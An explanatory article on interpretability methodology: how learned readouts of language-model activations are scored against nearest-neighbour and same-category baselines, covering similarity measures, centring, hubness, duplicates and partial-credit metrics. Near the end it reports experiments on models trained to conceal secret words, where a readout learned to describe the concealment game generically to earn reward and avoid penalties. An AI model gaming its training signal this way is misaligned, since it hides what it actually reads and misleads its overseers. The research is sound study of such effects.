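# Nearest-neighbour and same-category baselines for learned readouts of neural activations

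## What is a learned activation readout, and why does its score need a reference point?

A learned activation readout is a system trained to take in numbers from inside a neural network and return what they represent, as a label, a description or an answer to a question. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, build readouts because people can't interpret the raw numbers directly. To judge a readout, they compare its score with the scores of much simpler predictors, called baselines. Two baselines that need no training are the nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies the label of the most similar stored example, and the same-category baseline, which picks a random label from the correct category.

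### Activations, the residual stream and SAE features

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). At each of a stack of layers, the model computes an update for each token and adds it to that token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position, and most readouts take theirs from the residual stream. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) write h(ℓ,t)(x) for the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and token position t when the model processes the input x. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that recurs in this literature, has 32 layers, and each of its residual-stream activations holds 4,096 numbers. The model that supplies the activations is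 called the target model.

A readout's accuracy can depend heavily on which layer the activations come from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that one readout was 6% accurate on activations from halfway up the target model and 41% accurate on activations from three quarters of the way up.

Researchers commonly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, a particular mixture of many of the 4,096 numbers, since the individual numbers do not each match one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of such directions, called SAE features, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Li and colleagues measure how strongly a feature v is active in an activation h by the inner product ⟨h, v⟩, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Their dictionaries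 hold about 131,000 features for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

A feature usually comes with a label, written by a language model that has examined passages where the feature is strongly active. A feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be labelled "city names". These labels are often poor. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature labelled "The assistant should complete a code snippet". Text written to fit that label activated the feature only 2% of the time, and 51 features share the label. The same readout can accept a feature or an activation, because both are vectors of the same length.

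### The main kinds of readout

The linear probe is the oldest kind of readout still in wide use. It takes one activation, multiplies it by a learned set of weights for each class in a fixed list, and returns the class with the highest total. It learns the weights from activations whose classes are known. Reading out a new property requires training a new probe. The class list can be very short, as with a six-class probe in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer's activations.

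Untrained patching gets free text out of an activation without any training, so it is not strictly a learned readout, but papers on learned readouts nearly always report it too. In SelfIE and Patchscopes, two methods from 2024, the researcher writes a prompt such as "What is the meaning of X?", replaces the vector for X with the activation, and lets the language model continue. The weakness of this approach is that the researcher has to scale the activation by some factor α, and the best α differs from one vector to the next. With a bad α, the model still writes fluent descriptions, but they have little to do with the activation. Li and colleagues therefore tried SelfIE at five scales, from 1 to 50 times the original vector, and kept the best result.

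Pepper and colleagues replace the hand-tuned factor with a small trained adapter. Its simplest useful form is f(h) = αh + b, where α is one number and b (the bias) is a vector as long as the activation, which makes 4,097 trainable numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. The language model stays fixed. Training uses pairs of a vector and its label, and adjusts α and b so that the model assigns a higher probability to the label's words when f(h) is in the prompt. At test time, the model generates a description of a new vector. Adapters can also connect two different models. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses an adapter to convert one model's activations into artificial tokens for another model, which receives these tokens and a question but never the source text.

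Fine-tuned question-answerers go further and change the weights of the language model that produces the answer. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a model on questions about activations whose answers researchers know from the original text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training data to about a million examples of three sorts: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and prediction of the words before or after the point where the activation was taken. The input is a prompt with a layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder the method adds the activation v to the oracle's own vector h, after rescaling v to the same length:

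h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The output is free text. The explainers of Li and colleagues are the same kind of readout with a narrower task. They take an SAE feature and a question about what activates it, and produce the feature's label.

Natural language autoencoders need no labelled activations for their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z of a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor turns that text alone back into a vector. The training signal is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR is the reconstructor, and the verbalizer's reward rises as this distance falls. This objective does not require the text to be readable or true, so the researchers first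 train both models on summaries of ordinary text and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far.

### Why "60% correct" says little

Suppose a readout answers correctly for 60 of 100 test activations. If the questions are all yes-or-no, random guessing would get about 50 right. And if the correct answer is "no" in 60 of the 100 cases, a program that always prints "no" would also get 60 right, without using the activations.

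The same 60% score is further above chance when there are more possible labels. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test on essays by writers with nine different native languages, where a random guess at the writer's native language is right about 11% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues use 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about one secret word without stating it, so a random choice among the 20 words is right 5% of the time. Pepper and colleagues use 49,637 Wikipedia topics, so a score of 60% would be about thirty thousand times the rate of random guessing.

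A simple rescaling partly accounts for this. If s is the readout's score and c is a reference predictor's score, then (s − c)/(1 − c) is 0 for a readout that only matches the reference and 1 for a perfect one. A score of 60% becomes 0.20 against a reference of 50%, and 0.58 against a reference of 5%. But the rescaled score is only as informative as the reference used, and the yes-or-no case already has two possible references, 50% and 60%.

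Labels may also be related to one another. Exact match ignores this because it counts an answer only if it names the correct item. A graded score gives partial credit for related answers. For example, Li and colleagues have a language model rate each answer against the original label from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25. An average of 0.60 on such a scale could come from 60 answers scored 0.5 and 40 scored 0.75, none of them fully correct.

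Allowing several attempts per item also raises the score that random guessing would get. With 20 equally likely words, one random guess is right 5% of the time, while at least one of ten independent guesses is right about 40% of the time. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes how often a single description contains a target word from how often at least one of K descriptions does.

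Finally, the answer may be available from something other than the target model's internal state, such as the wording of the question. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) worry about "text inversion", in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text, as any model given the text could. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on Activation Oracles, raises the related concern that an oracle might combine scattered cues and conclude that a user is Irish, although the target model never drew that conclusion.

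### Training set, reference pool and held-out items

Whether a comparison is fair depends on which labelled examples each system can use. Researchers train the readout on the training set, which contains vectors and their labels. A baseline can take its answer from the reference pool, which contains stored activations or features and their labels. A held-out item is an activation or feature that researchers keep out of both and use only for testing. If a test item were in the pool, a nearest-neighbour search would find the item itself and return its label.

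Li and colleagues use the training set as the reference pool, so the readout and the baseline can use the same labelled features. The researchers hold out 1,550 SAE features, 50 per layer.

They hold out the vector, which does not always remove its label from the pool. Many SAE features have the same or nearly the same label, so the right answer for a held-out feature may well be in the pool under another feature. By contrast, each Wikipedia topic used by Pepper and colleagues has one vector, computed from a "Tell me about..." prompt by subtracting the average activation over all topics. The topic's labels are meant to fit it alone, so holding out the topic also removes its labels, and no lookup among the remaining topics could name it exactly.

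### The order of reference predictors

From weakest to strongest, the usual reference predictors are these:

1. A uniform guess has only the list of possible labels, and picks one at random.
2. The constant baseline has the labels of the training set but no information about the held-out item, and gives the same answer every time.
3. The same-category baseline has the correct category of the held-out item, taken from the answer key, and returns a random label from that category.
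4. The nearest-neighbour baseline has the held-out activation itself and the labelled reference pool, and returns the label of the most similar item.
5. A ceiling has the correct answer in some form, such as the item's original label, and gives a score that a readout is not expected to pass.

The order is approximate. With K possible labels, a uniform guess scores 1/K on average under exact match, however common each label is. A constant answer scores its label's share of the test items, which is at least 1/K for the most common label. The remaining baselines need not score in the listed order. If the correct category contains five labels, a random pick from it is right 20% of the time, so always answering with a label that covers 30% of the items does better. The same-category baseline also uses the correct category, which no readout is given, while the nearest-neighbour baseline uses the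 same activation as the readout.

Some scales have the constant baseline built in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A system that always returned the mean activation would score 0.

A trained readout can also behave much like a constant one. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on the Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one such oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, the same as a constant answer. But its score for "Yes" relative to "No" still differed between positive and negative cases. The area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher "Yes" score than a randomly chosen negative one,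 was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a constant predictor. So matching the constant baseline on accuracy does not prove that the activation had no influence.

The adapters of Pepper and colleagues show the constant part more directly. If the input is a vector of zeros, f(h) reduces to the bias b, so what the model writes doesn't depend on any activation. With this input, an adapter trained on one set of SAE labels produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", which is vague enough that it might earn partial credit on a fair number of features. The bias accounts for roughly 85% of the best adapter's improvement over the untrained method in validation loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct labels of vectors outside the training set. This loss also improves when the model gets the style and format of a label right, so the figure doesn't mean that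 85% of the adapter's accuracy is constant guessing.

A score also needs an upper reference point, which depends on the metric. Besides the graded judgement, Li and colleagues use a simulator score. A second model predicts from a description where a feature will be active, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activity, times 100. The original labels score 100 on the graded judgement by construction, but only 43.3 on the simulator score. A readout with a simulator score of 43 has therefore done about as well as the labels it was trained on, and because those labels are noisy, a readout can score slightly above them.

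## How is a nearest-neighbour baseline built?

Whoever builds a nearest-neighbour baseline has to make several choices, and each can change which label comes back. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fill the reference pool with vectors that already have labels.
2. Choose a similarity, which is a rule that turns two vectors into one number, higher when they are more alike.
3. Compute the similarity between the held-out vector and every vector in the pool, and find the highest.
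4. Return the label of that item, word for word.

Suppose the pool holds three SAE features labelled "city names", "legal terms" and "Python imports", and a held-out feature has similarities of 0.41, 0.08 and 0.02 to them. The baseline returns "city names". If the held-out feature's own label is "European capitals", this scores zero under exact match but gets some credit under a graded score. The baseline always returns the label of the most similar feature, even when that similarity is only 0.03.

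Li and colleagues write the baseline as

E_NN(v) = D( argmax over vᵢ in S_train of ⟨vᵢ, v⟩ )

Here v is the held-out vector and S_train is the training set. The argmax picks the feature vᵢ with the largest inner product with v, and D looks up that feature's description. They also define a variant that searches only the training features from the test item's own layer ℓ:

E_NN-layer(v, ℓ) = D( argmax over vᵢ in S_train,ℓ of ⟨vᵢ, v⟩ )

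The lookup is meant to give a rough estimate of how well a readout could do by memorising its training examples and interpolating between them. With a single neighbour, it only memorises, because it never blends two labels. Neither formula rescales the vectors or subtracts a mean.

### Inner product or cosine

The inner product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them:

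⟨u, v⟩ = ‖u‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(u, v)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. When stored vectors are ranked by their inner product with a held-out vector, their lengths affect the ranking. The held-out vector's length does not, because it multiplies every inner product by the same amount.

If the query is (1, 1) and the pool contains (3, 0) and (1, 1), the inner products are 1×3 + 1×0 = 3 and 1×1 + 1×1 = 2. The nearest neighbour by inner product is therefore (3, 0), even though the pool contains an exact copy of the query. The cosines are about 0.71 and 1, so the nearest neighbour by cosine is the copy.

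Inner product and cosine give the same ranking if all the stored vectors have the same length. This may well be the case for Li and colleagues, whose features come from SAEs that He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained on Llama-3.1-8B in *Llama Scope*. Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction of the activation. After training, He and colleagues rescaled every decoder vector to length 1 and adjusted the encoder vectors to compensate, which left the encoder vectors with different lengths. For these features, the choice between inner product and cosine therefore matters only if the pool contains encoder vectors. Pepper and colleagues train their adapters on decoder vectors, on the grounds that these directly represent directions in activation space. The choice also matters for a pool of raw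 activations, because their lengths vary from one token position to the next.

### Anisotropy and centring

Activations tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured it in three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. If the vectors were spread evenly over all directions, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words would be 0. The average differed from 0 in almost every layer and was generally higher in later layers. In GPT-2's last layer, it was close to 1.

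A large shared mean can make different vectors look nearly identical by cosine similarity. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Their mean is (10, 0). Subtracting it from both, which is called centring, leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

Anisotropy can be an even bigger problem when the query is a full activation and the pool holds SAE features, as in one of Li and colleagues' tests. Suppose the pool contains (1, 0), labelled "common words", and (0, 1), labelled "city names". The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) both have an inner product of 10 with the first feature, and of 1 and −1 with the second, so the lookup returns "common words" for both. Centring subtracts their mean, (10, 0), which turns (10, 1) into (0, 1), and the lookup then returns "city names" for it.

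The general case follows from splitting the inner product in two. If h is the activation and m is the mean activation, then

⟨vᵢ, h⟩ = ⟨vᵢ, m⟩ + ⟨vᵢ, h − m⟩

The term ⟨vᵢ, m⟩ is the same for every activation, so it always favours features that point along the mean. Subtracting m from the query removes it. Subtracting m from the stored vectors as well would not change an inner-product ranking any further, because it shifts every candidate's score by the same amount. It could change a cosine ranking, because it alters the stored vectors' lengths and directions.

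Li and colleagues also test their readouts on differences between two activations, where the shared part largely cancels out without centring. Anisotropy should therefore degrade an uncentred lookup more on full activations than on differences, although we can't determine the size of the effect from the formula alone.

The mean for the topic vectors of Pepper and colleagues comes from the whole dataset, but a mean can also come from a smaller reference set. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) averages a word's activations over its tokens, then subtracts the mean activation of 100 baseline words at the same layer. Computing the mean separately for each layer is sensible, since a single mean for all layers would not remove each layer's offset. The mean should exclude held-out items, because otherwise the baseline would use information about the test set.

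### Whitening

Centring does not help if some of the numbers in an activation vary far more than others. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) writes the cosine as a sum with one term for each number in the vector, and calculates each term's average contribution. A small set of "rogue dimensions" dominated the similarity between any two tokens. The thousands of other numbers would then have little influence on which neighbour a raw cosine search selects.

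Suppose that, after centring, the first number typically varies by 100 and the second by 1. The vectors (100, 1) and (90, −1) have a cosine of more than 0.999. Dividing each number by its typical variation gives (1, 1) and (0.9, −1), with a cosine of about −0.05. Whitening goes one step further and also removes correlations between the numbers. It replaces u by Σ^(−1/2)(u − m), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of numbers varies together. The inner product of two whitened vectors is

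(u − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − m)

and every direction now has the same spread.

That equal treatment can make a lookup worse, because a direction with hardly any variation may contain mostly noise. Pepper and colleagues found that about 200 directions account for over 90% of the variance in their Wikipedia topic vectors. Full whitening would give each of the remaining 3,900 or so directions as much weight as each of those 200. SAE decoder vectors spread across nearly the whole space, so the risk is smaller for them. The covariance matrix for vectors of 4,096 numbers also has more than eight million distinct entries, so estimating it takes far more data than estimating a mean. A researcher would have to test on a validation set whether whitening helps or hurts.

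### Which layers, and how large a pool

A pool drawn from all layers contains the pool for any one layer, so its best match is always at least as similar. But the match may come from a layer where a similar direction means something else. Some evidence suggests this is not a serious problem. When Li and colleagues removed the layer number from their readout's question, or gave a wrong one, about three quarters of the words in its answers stayed the same. Pepper and colleagues trained one adapter on features from all 32 layers, and it did slightly better than 32 adapters trained on one layer each. But they point out that the adapter's bias might explain this by steering the language model in a way that helps at every layer. For the lookup itself, Li and colleagues found that searching all layers worked better than searching one on Llama-3.1-8B, while on Gemma-2-9B the difference was within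 the margin of error. Since running both searches takes little compute, it seems best to report both.

A larger pool of features is more likely to contain a close match. He et al. trained dictionaries of two sizes at each layer, with about 32,000 and 131,000 features. The larger dictionary at layer 15 has a feature that is active only on Brexit, while the most similar feature in the smaller dictionaries concerns historical movements in general. A lookup in a smaller dictionary would therefore give the Brexit feature the related but much too broad label "historical movements". Li et al. varied the pool size directly. With 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the full pool), the lookup reached 55% to 75% of its full-pool score, depending on the test.

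The size of a pool is easy to leave unclear. In their main text, Li and colleagues describe 131,000 features for each layer, but an appendix gives 32,000 per layer and 131,000 in total. Only 131,000 per layer is consistent with the 0.8% figure. Across the 31 layers that had labels, this gives a pool of up to about four million vectors, some thirty times the total in the appendix. An exact search over four million vectors takes roughly 17 billion multiplications per query, which ordinary hardware can easily handle, so there is little need for faster approximate methods that can miss the true neighbour.

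It also helps to know whether the nearest item is close. He and colleagues calculated that among 131,000 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, it is very unlikely that any pair has a cosine above 0.186. The highest cosine in their simulation was 0.10. Among 36 neighbouring features related to wars, pandemics and other disasters, the lowest cosine between any two was 0.28. They caution that cosine doesn't directly measure similarity of meaning, although features with a high cosine tended to have similar interpretations.

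A threshold like this assumes that unrelated vectors have cosines close to 0. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found that average cosines in Transformers were far outside the range that random vectors with no preferred direction would produce. The threshold is therefore of little use for activations unless the researcher centres them first.

### One neighbour or several

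A single neighbour may have a bad label, and looking at the k most similar items gives some protection against this. With a fixed list of classes, the baseline can take a majority vote. Free-text labels rarely repeat exactly, so the baseline needs another way to combine them:

- It can return the most typical label. A text-embedding model converts each of the k labels to a vector, and the baseline picks the label with the highest average similarity to the others. If the labels are "city names", "names of cities", "European capitals" and "airport codes", one of the first two will probably win.
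- A language model can write one summary of all k labels. This may give a better answer, but the baseline then includes a capable trained model and is no longer a simple lookup.
- The researcher can score all k labels and keep the highest score. This uses the answer key, so the result is an upper limit on what a lookup could achieve by choosing among those labels.

Keeping the best of k neighbours is fair only if the readout gets the same number of attempts. Pepper and colleagues give every method six candidate labels per SAE feature. If the scoring is partly random, the highest of six scores is likely to be inflated by chance, even when all six labels are identical. So they choose the best candidate in one round of scoring, then score it again with a fresh random seed and report only the new score. The same procedure would work for k neighbours.

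Even a single neighbour can have several labels. Pepper and colleagues' Wikipedia topics have an average of 16.9 descriptions each, which vary in detail. A lookup could return the article's title, a random description or all the descriptions, and these would get different scores under a metric that rewards detail.

### Hubs

In a space with many dimensions, a few stored items can be the nearest neighbour of many others. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which introduces a software package for studying this problem, calls these items hubs, and calls items that are never another item's neighbour antihubs. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that two measures of this imbalance rise with the number of dimensions, and argues that the imbalance arises from the general geometry of such spaces and doesn't require a particular distribution of data.

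With 1,000 held-out items and a pool of 1,000 stored ones, the lookup would use each label once if the answers were evenly distributed. If 20 hubs instead supply 600 of the answers, the other 980 stored items share the remaining 400, so the lookup never uses at least 580 of the labels. For most queries, it then behaves like a constant baseline with 20 possible answers. This makes it a weaker test of memorisation, since a readout could beat it just by using the neglected labels.

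Anisotropy is one source of hubs. The average inner product of a stored vector vᵢ with the queries is ⟨vᵢ, m⟩, where m is now the mean query, so stored vectors that point along m have high average similarity to the queries. Centring the queries makes this average 0 for every stored vector. This removes the advantage, but hubs can remain for other reasons.

Researchers measure hubness by counting how often each item appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. If the counts are strongly skewed, a few items appear very often. The Robin Hood index is the share of places in the neighbour lists that would have to be reassigned for every item to appear equally often. In the example above, it would be 0.58 if the 400 remaining answers all came from different items. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), a study of words that describe piano performances, treats a skewness above 1.0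 and a Robin Hood index above 0.25 as significant hubness.

Several methods reduce hubness. One is mutual proximity, which treats two items as close only if each is close to the other relative to the rest of the pool. Hubs rarely meet this condition. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) tested mutual proximity on sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. In every model with a skewness above 3, a normalisation step followed by mutual proximity lowered the error rate of nearest-neighbour classification. Training the embedding model on more data did not solve the hubness problem.

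These corrections need care in a one-neighbour lookup. In the piano study, a correction set for neighbourhoods of eight items improved results by about 20% around that size but made them worse for smaller neighbourhoods. Hubs are also not necessarily errors, since a hub in a pool of labelled features might represent something common and have the right label for many of the items that retrieve it. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven methods for reducing hubness and observes that researchers have paid little attention to whether hubness is always harmful.

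None of these measurements come from label lookup in activations. SAE decoder vectors use nearly all of their 4,096 dimensions, so hubness is a reasonable worry for them, but its size should be measured in each pool.

### Duplicates

Duplicates work in the baseline's favour, because the nearest item may be the held-out item under another name. If a share p of the held-out items have a twin in the pool with the same label, and the search finds it, the score is

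p + (1 − p) · s

where s is the score on the other items. With p = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the total is 0.58. What this does to the meaning of a win is a matter for later. The more immediate problem is that duplicates get into a pool in several ways, even when the researcher has held out every test vector.

Dictionaries trained on the same activations learn similar features. He et al. found much more similarity than chance would predict between the features of two types of SAE trained at the same layer. If a researcher merges several dictionaries and then splits the features at random, versions of one feature can end up on both sides of the split. The same could happen with dictionaries from neighbouring layers, since each layer only adds an update to the residual stream. Only an all-layer search would find these cross-layer copies.

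Raw activations from different positions in one document tend to be highly correlated, which is why He and colleagues shuffle theirs before training. Splitting tokens at random puts neighbouring tokens in both the pool and the test set. Assigning each document entirely to one or the other avoids this.

Duplicates can also come from shared labels. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) used a language model to write a short explanation for each of 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small model, then converted the explanations to vectors and mapped them. Many of the explanations overlapped, although others were rare or highly specific. Repeated labels raise the lookup's score only when the search returns an item with the right label. Two nearly identical vectors help less if the labelling model described them differently, especially when scoring requires an exact match.

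A simple check is to delete from the pool every item whose cosine similarity with the held-out item exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9, and run the lookup again. If the score falls sharply, much of it came from near-copies.

### What a paper should report

For another researcher to rebuild the baseline and judge how strong it is, a paper should give:

1. The contents of the pool: raw activations, encoder vectors or decoder vectors, with the number of items per layer and in total, and whether the readout trained on exactly the same labelled items.
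2. The similarity measure, along with any rescaling, centring or whitening, and the data that supplied the mean and covariance.
3. The layers searched, preferably with separate results for all layers and for the test item's own layer.
4. The number of neighbours, the rule for turning their labels into one answer, and the number of attempts that the readout had.
5. The way the researchers split the data (by vector, feature, document or topic), and the score after they remove near-duplicates at a stated threshold.
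6. The typical similarity between a held-out item and its nearest neighbour, compared with the similarity of random pairs.
7. A measure of hubness, such as the skewness of the neighbour counts or the share of answers that come from the ten most-copied items.
8. The validation set on which the researchers chose among these options, which must not overlap with the held-out items, and the score of the plain version next to the best one.

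## How is a same-category baseline built, and what should it score?

The same-category baseline uses the answer key instead of the activation. Suppose a held-out activation represents Lisbon, and the answer key puts Lisbon in a category of 50 European cities. The baseline picks one of the 50 at random and returns, say, "Oslo". Its average score estimates the expected score of a predictor that always identifies the right category but guesses at random within it.

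Building one takes four steps:

1. Assign every label to a category.
2. For each held-out item, look up the correct category in the answer key.
3. Pick a random label from that category.
4. Score the pick with the same metric as the readout, and average over many picks.

The second step gives the baseline the correct category, which a readout has to infer from the activation. A readout must identify the subject as a European city before it can choose between Lisbon and Oslo, and it may answer "types of cheese" instead, an error the baseline can't make. The baseline's score therefore measures how much credit a given metric gives for getting the category right, not what an untrained system could achieve.

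Picking one random label from the same category for each item gives a noisy average. With 500 held-out items and a 2% chance of a correct pick on each, a single pass gets 10 right on average, but 5 or 15 would be unsurprising. If picks are scored by exact match, a formula gives the average without any sampling. If a language model judges the picks, scoring each item against all 50 labels in its category would take 25,000 judgements. Twenty random picks per item would take 10,000 and leave very little noise.

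### Which labels the baseline may pick

The researcher has to decide whether the baseline may pick the true answer. If it may not, its exact-match score is zero by construction, and only a graded score tells us anything. That graded score, which we can call g, is the average credit for a wrong label from the right category. If the baseline may pick the true answer, and the category contains n different labels, its score is

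1/n + (1 − 1/n) · g

With g = 0.5 and 50 labels in the category, the two versions score 0.50 and 0.51, so the choice between them hardly matters. It matters much more with two labels, where they score 0.50 and 0.75.

Removing only the held-out feature from the category doesn't exclude its label if other features share it. Pepper and colleagues describe 51 SAE features with the same code-snippet label. If all 51 belonged to a category of 1,000 features, removing the held-out one would leave 50 copies of its label among 999 features, and a random pick would return the "excluded" answer about 5% of the time. To exclude the answer, the researcher has to remove every feature with that label.

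Repeated labels also mean that picking a random feature differs from picking a random label. Say a category has five labels, one of which belongs to 60% of the items and the other four to 10% each. There are three ways to choose:

- A uniform pick from the five labels is right 20% of the time.
- A pick weighted by frequency, which is what copying the label of a random item amounts to, is right 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40% of the time.
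- Always answering with the most common label is right 60% of the time.

The last of these always gives the same answer within a category, and it is the hardest of the three to beat on exact match. If a readout has only learned which labels are common, comparing it with a uniform random pick makes it look better than it should.

The baseline also needs as many attempts as the readout gets. Pepper and colleagues' tests use six candidates. Six different picks from a category of 50 include the true answer 12% of the time, compared with 2% for one pick.

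### The expected score under exact match

Suppose there are N equally likely test items, each with its own label, in C categories. Category c contains n_c items. A test item comes from this category with probability n_c/N, and the baseline then picks the right label with probability 1/n_c. The category's contribution to the score is

(n_c/N) · (1/n_c) = 1/N

With C categories, the total is C/N. The category sizes cancel out, so the formula also holds when some categories are much larger than others.

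With 500 items in 10 categories of 50, the same-category baseline scores 10/500, or 2%. A uniform guess over all 500 labels scores 0.2%, so knowing the correct category makes a guess ten times as likely to be right.

If the test items are not equally likely, the score is the sum of P(c)/n_c over categories, where P(c) is the share of test items from category c. The word analogies in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* show how much this can matter. The researchers add and subtract the activations of three words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman", and check whether the resulting description contains the fourth word, "queen". Their data has 573 word pairs in 14 subjects, such as currencies and past tenses, with 23 to 116 pairs per subject.

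A baseline that is given the subject and picks one of its possible answers at random would score 14/573, or 2.4%, if each pair counted equally. The researchers combine pairs within each subject, so a subject with n pairs produces n(n − 1) questions, and subjects with many pairs account for most of the questions. The baseline scores about 1.8% if each question counts equally and about 2.9% if each subject does. These figures ignore repeated answers, such as two cities in the same state. The baseline has to use the same weighting as the readout's score.

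The difference doesn't threaten the result here, because the descriptions included the target word 80% to 87% of the time when the activations came from that word's position. However, a description of several phrases can contain many words. If it typically included five possible answers from the subject, a matching baseline would also have to list five, which would raise its score about fivefold.

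### Partial credit can reverse a ranking

Now suppose the metric gives full credit for the exact answer and half credit for any other label from the right category. With 50 labels per category, the baseline scores

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51

Suppose one readout, tested on 500 items, always finds the right category but gives the exact answer only 10% of the time. With half credit for the right category, it scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55, slightly above the random same-category baseline. A second readout, tested on the same items, gives the exact answer 40% of the time and otherwise answers from the wrong category. It scores 0.40, which is below the baseline, even though it names the correct item twenty times as often as the baseline does.

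The ranking depends on how much credit the metric gives for the category:

| Credit for a wrong label from the right category | Uniform guess | Same-category baseline | Vague readout | Hit-or-miss readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

The hit-or-miss readout scores lower than the vague readout once the credit exceeds one third, and lower than the baseline once the credit exceeds about 0.39. The readouts are the same in every row.

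Two separate numbers avoid this problem. Category accuracy, a, is the share of answers from the right category. Within-category accuracy, w, is the share of those answers that are exactly right. The exact-match score is a · w, and the graded score is

a · [w + (1 − w) · g]

The vague readout has a = 100% and w = 10%, the hit-or-miss readout has a = 40% and w = 100%, and the baseline has a = 100% by construction and w = 2%. Both readouts beat the baseline on w, the vague one by a factor of 5 and the hit-or-miss one by a factor of 50. A paper should report a and w separately, because a single graded score can't distinguish a readout that is always roughly right from one that is sometimes exactly right.

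Because w covers only the items where the readout found the category, it may cover only the easiest items. The hit-or-miss readout's perfect w comes from 200 of the 500 items. The paper should therefore report how many items w was computed on.

In practice, a readout can learn to describe the category correctly without getting much better at identifying the specific item. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an experiment on models that each conceal a secret word. The researchers trained a readout further on the differences between these models' activations and those of the original model, with a bonus for naming the secret word. In one run with a small bonus, words such as "hint" and "secret" appeared in nearly 100% of descriptions at almost every token position, but the readout showed little lasting improvement at naming the word itself. Descriptions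 that mentioned a secret were correct for every model in the test, because every model was concealing one.

In another run, the researchers penalized descriptions that named another model's secret word. General talk of concealment first fell, then rose sharply late in training. They suggest that describing the game had become safer than risking a penalty for naming the wrong word. Any training signal that rewards the right category and penalizes wrong specifics could have the same effect.

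Li and colleagues report the parts of an answer separately in two of their tasks, though these parts are not categories in the sense used here. In one task, a model predicts whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the target model's answer, and what the answer would be. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It predicted the answer itself correctly in 96.4% of cases where the answer stayed the same, but in only 10.3% of cases where it changed. A single average would have hidden this difference.

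### Scoring the readout's answer against other items' labels

A random label can differ from a readout's answer in length and style as well as accuracy, which makes a graded comparison harder to interpret. The researcher can instead keep the readout's answer and swap the label, scoring the description of the Lisbon activation against "Lisbon", then against "Oslo", "Porto" and the other cities in the category. If the description is "a European city", it should score about the same on all of them. The difference between the score on the item's own label and the average score on the others measures how specific the answer is to that item.

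Subtracting the same-category baseline ranks the two imaginary readouts more sensibly. The vague readout scores 0.55 against the correct labels and about 0.51 against other labels from the same category, a difference of 0.04. The hit-or-miss readout scores 0.40 and 0.20, a difference of 0.20, so it now ranks higher despite its lower score against the correct labels.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a related test in its secret-word experiments, which use 20 concealing models for each original model, one per secret word. The researchers count how often the descriptions for each concealing model mention each of the 20 words, and arrange the counts in a table with a row for each model and a column for each word. The diagonal cells show correct mentions, and the 380 off-diagonal cells show mentions of another model's word.

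The 20 words effectively form one category. If a readout had only learned to name a common noun for such models, the diagonal counts would be no higher than the rest. For most words, they were considerably higher. The main exception was "book", which appeared in 40% of the descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B models whose secret was some other word. "Song" also appeared for many models. The high scores on these two words are therefore due in large part to the readout's general tendency to mention them.

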